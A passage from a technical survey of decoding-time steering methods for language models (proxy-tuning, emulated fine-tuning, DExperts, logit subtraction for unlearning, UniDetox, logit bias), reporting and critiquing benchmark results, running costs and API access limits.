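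On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model and its real chat version, but results varied widely between tests. It closed 97% of the gap on AlpacaFarm but only 53% on math, where it reached 32.0% compared with 51.8% for the real chat model. This measure also makes proxy-tuning look more effective than it is, because the 7-billion-parameter chat model alone would close about 76% of the same gap. The much larger base model contributes only about 12 percentage points.

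The proxy-tuned models beat the real chat models on open-ended answers to TruthfulQA questions. At 70 billion parameters, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned model's answers were true, compared with 85.8% of the chat model's, although slightly fewer were informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that fine-tuning a model's weights can damage. But on the multiple-choice version, the proxy-tuned model scored 59.2% and the chat model 68.3%. The smallest chat model also beat both larger ones on open-ended answers, so the advantage may come partly from the smallest model's style of answering.

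The TruthfulQA difference also includes the effect of a prompt, because Liu and colleagues gave the chat expert a system prompt asking for safe and honest answers but didn't give it to the base model or the anti-expert.

They tested other strengths, from α = 0.2 to 2, on the same questions. Truthfulness kept rising with α, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline more questions. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) notes that earlier methods of this kind fix the strength before generation starts.

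### When a larger base model helps

Liu and colleagues also tried experts with narrower training. For code, the expert was Code Llama 7B Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on code. For trivia and math, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on examples of each task. The anti-expert was always the original Llama 2 7B. They tested coding on HumanEval and DS-1000, measuring the percentage of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts.

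| Task | 7B expert alone | 13B pretrained | 13B proxy-tuned | 13B fine-tuned | 70B pretrained | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.9 | 33.7 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 | 53.6 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 36.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM | 40.6 | 6.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

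Proxy-tuning greatly improved the pretrained models at coding, but the small code model alone usually scored higher still. Only the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model beat it, by 1.8 points on HumanEval. Liu and colleagues explain this with the second formula, z⁺ + (z − z⁻). The difference z − z⁻ reflects general pretraining at a larger scale, which may not help a model already specialized in code. On DS-1000, adding the difference even seems to have hurt, since the steered 13-billion-parameter model scored 11 points below the small code model.

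The larger base model helped a great deal on trivia. The proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model came within half a point of the fine-tuned one, probably because large pretrained models store more facts and the small expert mainly supplies the answer format. Proxy-tuning with the math expert scored 53.9%, compared with 32.0% with the general chat expert, so part of the earlier shortfall in math came from the choice of expert.

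The math examples end with four hash signs followed by the answer. Only the expert had been trained on this format, yet the proxy-tuned models followed it in more than 99.7% of their solutions. This was possible because proxy-tuning omits the truncation step of DExperts, so the small models can promote tokens to which the base model assigns very low probability.

The large model doesn't have to come from the same family as the small ones. Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3.5 with Llama 2 models, and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B with two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models.

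### Which words change

Liu and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter model's predictions with and without proxy-tuning to see what the chat expert contributes. Proxy-tuning changed the most likely token at 13.5% of positions in math solutions and 24.6% in ToxiGen responses, with AlpacaFarm and TruthfulQA in between. Most changes came early in a response, but steering only the first few tokens didn't work well because the pretrained model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

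On TruthfulQA, the tokens that gained the most probability included "There" (as in "There is no scientific"), "common" ("is a common myth") and "provide" ("I cannot provide"). These phrases are used to reject a question's assumption or decline to answer it, and they contain few facts.

In math solutions, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the tokens the steered model chose by an average of 0.131 on the left of an equals sign and 0.056 on the right. Liu and colleagues conclude that proxy-tuning helps more with setting up a calculation than with stating its result. This fits the view that instruction tuning mostly changes style and reasoning, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Once a model has written "16 − 3 =", only one answer is correct, and the pretrained model probably already gives it a high probability, so steering can't add much there, whatever the expert has learned.

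### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues call their version of the method emulated fine-tuning. They derive it from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce responses that earn a high reward. In their account, fine-tuning looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward − β · D(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the pretrained model, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. For a prompt x and a complete response y with reward r(x, y), the solution is

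π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled

This equation also works in reverse. Given a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, the reward that fine-tuning appears to have maximized is

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

up to a constant that is the same for every response. With β = 1, a response that became eight times as likely during fine-tuning has a reward of log 8, or about 2.1.

Emulated fine-tuning calculates a reward from two small models, one pretrained and the other a fine-tuned version of it, and applies it to a large pretrained model. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the fine-tuned model's probability divided by the pretrained model's. The large model's probability is multiplied by the exponential of the reward, which undoes the logarithm. If fine-tuning made a response eight times as likely in the small model, the large model's probability for that response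 also rises eightfold before rescaling. In logits, this is z + z⁺ − z⁻, where z comes from the large model, z⁺ from the small fine-tuned model and z⁻ from the small pretrained one.

The derivation interprets the difference as a reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work, because any two models define such a reward and it may be a poor guide for the large model. The objective has the same form as the one in Dekoninck and colleagues' theorem, with the small models' log ratio as the reward. The method also has the same flaw as DExperts in the waiter example, because the rewards apply to whole responses while the method rescales probabilities at every token.

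Mitchell and colleagues, whose aim differed from that of proxy-tuning, wanted to find out what a model gains from more parameters during pretraining and what it gains from more during fine-tuning. The formula let them vary model size separately for each stage. "Up-scaling" applies a small model's fine-tuning to a large pretrained model, and "down-scaling" applies a large model's fine-tuning to a small pretrained one.

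They tested both on pairs of small and large models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families. GPT-4 judged how factual and how helpful the responses were to 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum. Up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models. Down-scaling mainly improved helpfulness. The results suggest that factual knowledge depends mostly on the size of the pretrained model, while helpfulness depends more on the size of the model during fine-tuning. This may be one reason proxy-tuning did so well on trivia.

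The factual scores depend on GPT-4's judgment, which is hard to verify. When human workers checked 100 responses for factual errors, they agreed with GPT-4 only 61% of the time. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, so the workers may have been less reliable than GPT-4.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether truncation helps. For tokens outside the small chat model's nucleus, they kept that model's probability instead of adjusting it with the two pretrained models. Factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt with a 95% nucleus, but rose to 0.352 with a 90% nucleus. Helpfulness barely changed. Extreme ratios therefore seem to be less of a problem here than in contrastive decoding, perhaps because the formula still includes the small fine-tuned model's probabilities.

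#### Helpful or harmless

Some requests force a choice between helpfulness and safety. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to steal a neighbor's guitars. They fine-tuned one Llama 2 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed their rewards:

z + λz_help + (1 − λ)z_safe − z⁻

Setting λ = 1 uses only the helpful expert, and λ = 0 uses only the harmless one. Intermediate values gave a smooth trade-off between the two without retraining, and using the 70-billion-parameter pretrained model as the base improved the trade-offs. This kind of control can also be misused, as the DExperts researchers acknowledged in 2021, because reversing the sign of the difference strengthens the unwanted attribute.

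### Subtracting knowledge

A model may have learned private information, copyrighted text, or events it shouldn't know about in a historical test. The most reliable way to remove this knowledge is to retrain the model from scratch without the relevant documents, but this is too expensive for large models. Researchers instead approximate the retrained model by taking the large model's logits, subtracting those of a small model that has the knowledge, and adding those of a small model that lacks it.

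A detoxified model can usually avoid abuse more than necessary without much harm, but a model that forgets should match the retrained one. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) gives the example of a recession that observers at the time considered 20% likely. A model that avoids mentioning the recession would give it too low a probability, which is as misleading in a test of investment strategies as a forecast based on hindsight.

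Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, used two 7-billion-parameter models to make Llama 2 13B forget a set of BBC news articles. One was trained on the articles to forget and the other on articles to keep. The table compares the result with a retrained model and with two methods that change the large model's weights.

| Model | Verbatim recall, forgotten articles | Questions about forgotten articles | Questions about kept articles |
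|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| Subtraction | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 |
| Negative preference optimization | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The best scores are those closest to the first row. A score of zero is a sign of damage, because even a model that never saw an article can guess some of its words and answers. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the text it should forget badly, left the model unable to answer questions on any topic. Subtraction came close to the retrained model on all three measures.

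Suriyakumar and colleagues also steered Llama 2 70B with 13-billion-parameter models. The task came from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictional authors, some of whom the model must forget. Subtraction came close to the retrained model in forgetting and scored about 62% on other knowledge, compared with 45% for the retrained model. The higher score is useful, but it means the method didn't reproduce the retrained model exactly.

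A one-sided version of this method lowers the logits of tokens that the forgetting model prefers but never raises any others. The original two-sided method worked better with a clean model that had never seen the forgotten text. When an existing unlearning method was used to approximate the clean model, the one-sided version tended to work better. One-sided penalties may therefore be a good choice when the expert is unreliable.

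#### Knowledge of the future

Merchant and Levy applied subtraction to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that had memorized company takeovers. They selected 41 deals that this model usually named and its 4-billion-parameter relative usually didn't, and divided them into two sets. They trained one small model on the deals to forget and another on the rest. When asked which companies a buyer might want as of the end of the year before a takeover, the steered model named the real target significantly less often. At α = 2, its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell only from 77.9% to 77.6%.

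The selection made the test easier. If the original small model already contains information about a deal, so do both copies, and that information largely cancels out of the difference. Merchant and Levy excluded such deals for a similar reason. To remove events that every available small model already has information about, they would need a small model trained only on older text.

A second test removed old information instead. When asked to build a stock portfolio, Gemma seemed to choose airlines based on their past reputations. Merchant and Levy subtracted a model trained on reports about Southwest and United from 2014 to 2016 and added one trained on reports from 2022 to 2024. This changed the choices in the intended direction, but the test covered only two airlines, so it does not show that the method works in general.

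Their 2026 paper includes a more systematic test on TOFU, with Llama 3.1 8B as the large model and two small models of 1 billion parameters each. One small model had trained on all the authors and the other on all except those to be forgotten. Merchant and Levy chose this design because there were nine times as many authors to keep as to forget. If one small model had trained only on the few authors to forget, the difference between the small models would also have reflected how much training each had received.

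| Model or method | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Subtraction, α = 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Suppressing 20 tokens | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Subtraction, built into the weights | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

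Subtraction matched the retrained model almost exactly. The variant in the fourth row, which suppresses the 20 tokens on which the small models differ most, has the highest overall score, but mainly because it forgets more than the retrained model does. That makes it a worse choice than subtraction for an accurate historical forecast.

The result depends on the strength, α. At α = 1, the overall score was 0.59, below that of negative preference optimization. With 3-billion-parameter small models, the best strength fell from 1.5 to 1.2, as one would expect if α converts small-model differences into large-model ones. Subtraction also does not consistently outperform other methods. On the news articles, Merchant and Levy found only a slight improvement on questions, and other methods were better at preventing verbatim recall.

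To avoid running three models, they trained the large model to imitate its own steered predictions on the text to be forgotten. This version is labeled "built into the weights" in the table. It scored slightly lower than direct subtraction but higher than all earlier methods. It did as well as the retrained model in a test that sampled many answers to check whether forgotten facts would reappear.

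The same arithmetic works on an image generator that produces pictures as a sequence of tokens. When Merchant and Levy subtracted knowledge of half the dog breeds in a dataset, images of those breeds showed the requested breed 20% of the time at α = 1, down from 97%. For the other breeds, the rate stayed at 96%. At α = 5, the subtracted breeds almost never appeared, but a judging model picked the steered images over the originals only 31% of the time.

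### Writing text that detoxifies other models

UniDetox, the method that Lu and colleagues compared with DExperts, uses the difference between a base model and a toxic model to produce training text. Soft contrastive decoding applies a similar idea to rewriting existing text. UniDetox works in three steps:

1. Lu and colleagues fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech.
2. They generate 640 texts of up to 256 tokens from softmax(log P − log P⁻), where P is the original GPT-2 XL and P⁻ is the toxic copy. They also apply the plausibility constraint from contrastive decoding.
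3. They fine-tune any other model on these texts.

Unlike the anti-only rule, this formula has no extra copy of the base model's logits, so the text's coherence depends mostly on the constraint.

Lu and colleagues justify the method with an approximation. If the toxic copy's weights θ⁻ differ only slightly from the original weights θ, the score of a text x is roughly

log P(x) − log P⁻(x) ≈ (θ − θ⁻) · ∇log P(x)

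The gradient ∇log P(x) is the direction in which training on the text x would move the weights. A high score means that this direction points away from the toxic copy, so training on such texts should make GPT-2 less toxic. This argument doesn't apply to a model with a different architecture, which has different weights and gradients, so only an experiment can show whether the same texts would detoxify it.

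The table shows toxicity probability on the ToxiGen prompts about disabilities. The "GPT-2 samples" column is the control, which uses training text from GPT-2 XL but no subtraction.

| Model | Unsteered | DExperts, anti-only | GPT-2 samples | UniDetox, low learning rate | UniDetox, high learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
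| LLaMA2-7B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

At the high learning rate, UniDetox greatly reduced toxicity in all three models. Lu and colleagues report that it was the best method for all three, but the anti-only variant of DExperts did slightly better on Falcon. UniDetox is easier to apply across models because the same texts and settings work for every model, while DExperts needs a compatible anti-expert and a suitable strength.

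The strong setting also made the models less varied and less capable. Dist-3 fell from about 0.45 to between 0.25 and 0.30, and MMLU accuracy fell by 4 to 5.5 percentage points. Perplexity fell below that of the unsteered models, which, together with the loss of variety, suggests that the text was predictable. Training at this setting went through the 640 texts nearly 38 times, so the models may have overfit them.

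It is also unclear how much the subtraction contributes. The control used only the low learning rate, and at that rate UniDetox beat it by just 0.01 to 0.03. Loosening the plausibility constraint increased the advantage on LLaMA2, where toxicity probability fell to 0.40, but on Falcon the result was 0.42, slightly worse than the control. Without a control at the high learning rate, the experiment can't separate the effect of the detoxifying text from the effect of intensive training on GPT-2's writing.

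Fine-tuning on text generated by GPT-2 can make a model that has already had safety training more toxic. For the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuning at the low learning rate raised toxicity probability from 0.26 to 0.30. The high rate lowered it to 0.13, but also reduced MMLU accuracy from 43.4% to 36.3%.

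## Speed, shared vocabularies and access to model scores

A model fine-tuned with UniDetox runs alone, but DExperts and proxy-tuning run three models for every token they generate. Those three models must share a vocabulary, and the user needs the base model's next-token probabilities. Since 2021, researchers have reduced the extra running time and found a way to combine models with different vocabularies, but access to closed models' probabilities has become more limited. In 2021, OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of GPT-3's 100 most likely tokens, while many of the company's newer models give none.

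### Running time

Liu and colleagues timed the detoxification methods on a single GPU. The table shows the average time for a continuation of up to 20 tokens.

| Method | Seconds | Relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered, or DAPT | 0.094 | 1 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| DExperts, medium experts | 0.240 | 2.6 |
| DExperts, anti-only | 0.248 | 2.6 |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 |
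| DExperts, large experts | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 |

DAPT is as fast as GPT-2 because it changes only the weights. PPLM is slow because it makes ten gradient updates for each token.

The two small experts together have less than a third of GPT-2 Large's parameters, yet they double the running time. This is probably because a model computes its layers one after another. The small experts have 24 layers between them, compared with 36 in GPT-2 Large, so they take more time than their parameter count suggests.

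The relative slowdown shrinks as the base model grows. In the proxy-tuning study, Liu and colleagues used the same pair of 7-billion-parameter models to steer two sizes of Llama 2. The table compares the time each steered model took to generate 512 tokens with the time taken by a fine-tuned model of the same size running alone.

| Base model | Fine-tuned model alone | Proxy-tuned | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
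| 13 billion parameters | 16.4 s | 41.6 s | 25.2 s |
| 70 billion parameters | 55.7 s | 88.2 s | 32.4 s |

The small models added a similar amount of time to the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models, which made the first 2.5 times slower and the second only 1.6 times slower. A prompt-defined anti-expert scales less well because it requires a second run of the base model for every token. For a 70-billion-parameter base model, that second run takes about five times as much computation as running two 7-billion-parameter models.

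Most of the delay in proxy-tuning comes from running the three models in turn. Each model computes its logits independently before the program combines them, so the three can run at the same time on separate GPUs. In a pilot test, this took about as long as running a single fine-tuned model but used three GPUs instead of one.

### Checking several tokens at once

Speculative sampling reduces the number of model runs without changing the output distribution. A model needs one run for each token it generates, but it can compute predictions for every position in existing text in a single run. In the usual version, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them together.

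Dekoninck and colleagues extended this idea to combinations of models. One part of the formula drafts the text, and the program postpones running the other models until there are several tokens to check. With a base model and one other model, it works as follows:

1. The base model drafts several tokens, for example four.
2. The other model reads all four in a single run and gives its logits for each position.
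3. For the first token, the program divides the combined probability by the base model's probability. If the result is at least 1, it keeps the token. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the result.
4. It checks the remaining tokens in the same way until it rejects one.
5. It replaces the rejected token with one that the base model proposes too rarely, and discards the rest of the draft. The base model then continues from there.

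If all four tokens pass, they have taken five runs instead of eight.

The earlier example with "his", "her" and "a" shows why the result is exact. The base model gives "her" a probability of 40%, while DExperts gives it 2%, so the program keeps a drafted "her" 5% of the time. It always keeps "his" and "a", which DExperts raises from 30% to 49%. The program drafts and then rejects "her" 38% of the time, and it replaces it with "his" or "a" with equal probability. "Her" therefore appears 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of the time, and "his" and "a" each appear 30% + 19% = 49% of the time.

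With more models, the program repeats the check. It might compare the base model's draft with a combination of base model and expert, then compare the surviving tokens with the full formula. Dekoninck and colleagues proved that this chain of checks still gives the correct distribution. Each model can run after a different number of tokens, and they chose these numbers using a trial run on ten samples. Classifiers, however, have to run at every token.

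The tests used Llama 2 13B Chat, with up to four prompts acting as separate models. They also included a simple autocompletion table, which predicts the next token from the previous one and drafts text for the model itself.

| Combination | Runs per token, ordinary | Runs per token, speculative | Time per token, ordinary | Time per token, speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1.00 | 0.80 | 24.9 ms | 22.8 ms |
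| Two prompts | 2.00 | 1.03–1.12 | 48–49 ms | 30–33 ms |
| Four prompts, weaker steering | 4.00 | 1.32 | 97.0 ms | 43.3 ms |
| Four prompts, stronger steering | 4.00 | 1.44 | 97.0 ms | 46.1 ms |

Dekoninck and colleagues call the remaining overhead marginal. That is a reasonable description of the number of runs, but four prompts still took almost twice as long as one. A run that checks several tokens takes longer than one that produces a single token, and the comparisons also take time.

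The savings also shrink as steering gets stronger, because the combined distribution moves further from the base model's and the program rejects more of the draft. The timed combinations only added attributes such as formality or cheerfulness, with weights of at most 1. Detoxification with α = 2 may save less time, at least in passages where the expert's and anti-expert's predictions often differ.

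### Models with different vocabularies

Adding logits makes sense only if each entry refers to the same token in every model. The original DExperts tests met this condition because GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary. But suppose one model has a token for "unkind", while another splits the word into "un" and "kind". The second model has no logit for "unkind", and its logit for "un" also covers "unable" and "unfair". Matching tokens by spelling doesn't solve this, because "un" stands for a different set of words in each model.

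Developers often publish their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, even when they keep a model's weights private. Liu and colleagues point out that this lets others steer a closed model with small open models that use the same vocabulary. If no such models exist, someone has to train them.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* presents a more general solution. Computers store all text as bytes, which have only 256 possible values. The paper's method, ByteSampler, converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. The usual formula can then combine these probabilities one byte at a time.

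Suppose the text so far is "The film was g". One model has three tokens that fit: "good" with a probability of 30%, "great" with 20% and "grim" with 10%. The next letter is "o" for "good" and "r" for "great" and "grim", so each letter accounts for half of the 60% total. Another model might give "good" 15%, the fragment "gre" 20% and "grim" 5%. For this model, "o" has a probability of 37.5% and "r" 62.5%. Both models now have predictions for the next letter, which can be compared even though their tokens differ.

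The text so far can correspond to several token sequences. ByteSampler builds a tree of all the sequences that match it, allowing only the last token to extend past the end of the text. It discards sequences that the model's tokenizer would never produce, such as "Hello", " wor" and "ld" where the tokenizer always uses "Hello" and " world". Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging neighboring pieces of text in a fixed order. Under this encoding, a sequence is valid exactly when every pair of adjacent tokens is valid, so ByteSampler only needs to check pairs. The tree stays small because the sequences differ only near the end.

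A simpler conversion runs the tokenizer on the unfinished text and has the model continue from there. This works badly when the text stops in the middle of a token. After "Hello wor", OLMo 2 1B gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.05%, because the tokenizer never split "world" that way in the training data. Over 100,000 English documents, this approach had a prediction error of 6.94 bits per character. ByteSampler's error was 0.87, almost the same as the 0.85 for the model's ordinary token predictions.

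ByteSampler's main drawback is speed. An English token averages about 4.5 characters, so writing byte by byte takes more than four times as many steps as writing token by token. ByteSampler also works only with tokenizers that use byte-pair encoding.

The researchers tested it by proxy-tuning the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The expert was OLMo 2 1B Instruct, and the anti-expert was the same model before instruction training.

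| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Proxy-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, open-ended instructions | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| GSM, math problems | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

On math and MMLU, the combination did much better than either model alone. Llama alone scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, so the pretrained model probably failed to answer in the required way. Steering seems to have helped it use knowledge it already had. On open-ended instructions, the combination only matched the small expert, although the paper describes it as consistently better. The comparison leaves out Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so it doesn't show how close proxy-tuning comes to ordinary fine-tuning.

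### What closed models reveal

Steering a closed model doesn't require its weights, since log-probabilities work as well as logits. But the steering program has to choose each token itself, add it to the text, and send the text back to the model to get the next probabilities.

DExperts needs the base model's scores for possible next tokens. In 2021, OpenAI's API provided these for GPT-3, but only for the 100 most likely tokens at each step. This limit probably mattered little, since DExperts normally considers only the base model's nucleus, the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold.

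By the time of the proxy-tuning study, the API for GPT-3.5 was much more restrictive. It gave log-probabilities for only the top five tokens. A program also could not supply the beginning of a reply for the model to continue, so steering could affect only the first token.

Liu and colleagues therefore used multiple-choice questions, where the first token can be the whole answer. They wanted to update GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021, so it could answer news questions from June 2022 to December 2023. The expert was Llama 2 7B further trained on recent articles, and the anti-expert was the original Llama 2 7B. The models' different vocabularies didn't matter, because the method only adjusted the scores for A, B, C and D.

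| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on recent articles | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.2% |
| GPT-3.5, proxy-tuned | 56.5% |

The improvement of 2.3 percentage points is small but statistically significant, and it shows that two weak models can add useful information to a stronger one. However, the researchers used Google to find ten articles for each test question, so the expert was trained on material chosen for the test. Training it on general news would probably have helped less.

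Nobody can repeat this experiment with the same model, because OpenAI announced that it would shut down that version of GPT-3.5 in September 2024 (*Create chat completion*, OpenAI API documentation). According to the same documentation, the available settings depend on the model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

Developers report that access to log-probabilities in 2026 depends on the model and its settings. Log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", according to an error message one developer quotes in the OpenAI forum discussion *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Turning reasoning off sometimes restores them. In a test described in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities with reasoning off, but not when its answer had to follow a fixed data format. The older GPT-4.1 returned them even with such a format.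 Another developer got the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano, according to *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, but that model's announced shutdown date was October 23, 2026.

Some newer models may not offer this option. EvoLink, which resells access to AI models, reports that users can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the earlier restriction still applies, these models won't return log-probabilities. This evidence is weaker than official documentation, but it suggests that OpenAI's most capable models are now harder to steer from outside than GPT-3 was.

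DExperts may not work even with a model that returns log-probabilities. OpenAI's chat interface still generates a reply to a conversation, so users may still be able to steer only one token, as with GPT-3.5. Models with public weights avoid both problems because anyone who runs them can read all the logits and choose every token.

### Learning a fixed bias

Some APIs let users change a model's logits without seeing them. A setting called logit bias adds a chosen number to a token's logit at every step. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer found that a chat version of GPT-5 accepted this setting but didn't return log-probabilities. That model has since been scheduled for shutdown.

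Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, tested how much a model can improve with a single set of biases. Their formula is

softmax(z + δ)

where δ contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. DExperts adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) instead, which changes with the text. A fixed δ needs no expert or anti-expert and adds almost no running time.

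To improve accuracy, Cohen and colleagues learn δ as follows:

1. The model answers a set of training questions, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The program picks random positions in the answers and records the token at each position, along with the probability p that the model gave it.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, it adds up 1/p over the recorded appearances in right answers and divides the sum by the total number of recorded positions.
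4. It adds a small constant to each score, takes the logarithm and subtracts the average over the vocabulary.

Dividing by p stops common tokens from scoring highly just because they appear often. Suppose the program records 1,000 positions, and one token always has a probability of 50%. It appears about 500 times, and if 150 of those are in right answers, its score is 150 / 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.30. A token that always has a probability of 1% appears about ten times. If four of those are in right answers, its score is 4 / 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.40, so it gets a larger bias. But if only three were in right answers, its score would also be 0.30. Scores for rare tokens are therefore noisy, and the constant in the last step reduces the effect of this noise.

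The derivation starts from the same kind of objective as emulated fine-tuning. The ideal correction depends on the preceding text, so a fixed bias can reproduce it exactly only if each token needs the same relative correction in every context.

The gains were modest, and fine-tuning the model's weights worked better. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from 30.3% to 33.1% on the math benchmark MATH. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it improved from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so it answered 13 correctly instead of 10. The learned biases mostly favored features of well-presented solutions, such as mathematical formatting, digits and a clear ending.

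Cohen and colleagues also trained biases to make answers shorter. On MATH, the average length fell from 941 to 864 tokens for Llama and from 316 to 299 for Gemma 2 9B, but barely changed for Qwen3 4B. Fine-tuning reduced Llama's average to 466 tokens.

The method still needs the probability of each recorded token to learn the biases, though not to apply them. A model that accepts logit biases but doesn't expose its probabilities could therefore use a finished δ but couldn't supply the data to learn one. The experiments used open models, so they don't show whether a commercial API would accept biases for a full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

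A fixed bias is also poorly suited to detoxification because it treats a word the same way in every context. DExperts can penalize "her" after "he grabbed" but not after "he thanked". Cohen and colleagues didn't test toxicity, but the fixed bonus for non-toxic words that Gehman and colleagues tried in 2020 had the same limitation.

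## Anti-experts compared with prompting, training and changing a model's internals

When DExperts appeared in 2021, most language models could only continue a text. Most deployed models now follow instructions, so a user who wants inoffensive text can ask for it. In a direct comparison, asking worked better than DExperts. Training a model to avoid toxic text can also work at least as well as DExperts, and it needs no extra models at run time. The case for an anti-expert is strongest when the base model doesn't follow instructions.

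### Asking for harmless text

In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) compared DExperts with one-line instructions on Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. The instruction for avoiding toxicity was "Continue the text Make the output nontoxic". Three crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 10 for fluency and for how well it met the requirement. Most tasks had 50 prompts, but the news task had 20. Ashok wrote the human texts.

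| Task | Unsteered | DExperts | Instruction | Human | Fluency, DExperts | Fluency, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxicity | 6.48 | 7.22 | 7.86 | 7.92 | 7.15 | 7.66 |
| Positive sentiment | 7.26 | 7.39 | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.84 | 7.44 |
| World news | 6.79 | 7.20 | 7.89 | 7.84 | 6.40 | 7.72 |
| Sensationalism | 7.08 | 6.91 | 7.20 | 7.24 | 7.12 | 7.52 |
| Excitement | 6.76 | 6.84 | 7.53 | 7.44 | 7.02 | 7.58 |

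The instruction beat DExperts on every task, in both quality of control and fluency, and came close to the human texts. With so few prompts, some individual gaps could be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent.

For toxicity and sentiment, DExperts steered the pretrained version of Mistral, while prompting used the instruction-tuned version. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap between their results, because FUDGE, which steers with a trained classifier, got almost the same toxicity rating on both versions (7.38 and 7.35).

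The tuning is a more serious weakness. Ashok chose each method's settings by scoring five sample outputs per setting on the sentiment task, which is very few for a method as sensitive to its strength as DExperts. However, the instructions won without any tuning.

One published example shows how an instruction can fail. Asked for a positive continuation of "And ignorance of them contributes", the instruction-tuned model wrote "to the overall quality of life", which is positive but absurd. DExperts wrote a sensible continuation about the spread of misinformation, but it wasn't positive.

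Instructions also failed when they required counting. With an instruction to write five words, only 12% of continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts had exactly five, and with an instruction to use two verbs, none had exactly two. Ashok and Póczos didn't run DExperts on these tasks. Speculatively, an expert trained on five-word continuations might learn when to stop.

As in the PREADD tests, asking pretrained-only models for harmless text often made their output more toxic. In their UniDetox study, Lu and colleagues put a short or a long safety instruction before the ToxiGen prompts about disabilities. With the short and long instructions respectively, toxicity probability rose from 0.41 to 0.49 and 0.53 on GPT-2 XL, and from 0.49 to 0.55 and 0.53 on LLaMA2-7B. It rose from 0.53 to 0.57 with either instruction on Falcon-7B, and fell only on OPT-6.7B, from 0.82 to 0.67 and 0.74. The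 anti-only variant of DExperts reduced toxicity on all four models.

### Training a model to avoid toxic text

Training changes the model once, so it runs at its usual speed afterwards. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, trained GPT-2 Large with a form of reinforcement learning and compared it with DExperts. Quark repeats three steps:

1. The model continues a set of training prompts, and Perspective API scores each continuation.
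2. The program sorts all the continuations by toxicity into five equal groups and gives each group its own label, a special token.
3. The model trains to predict each continuation when it sees the prompt and the group's label, with a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2's predictions.

In later rounds, and after training, the model generates text conditioned on the label of the least toxic group. The labels work much like the control codes in CTRL, except that the training text comes from the model.

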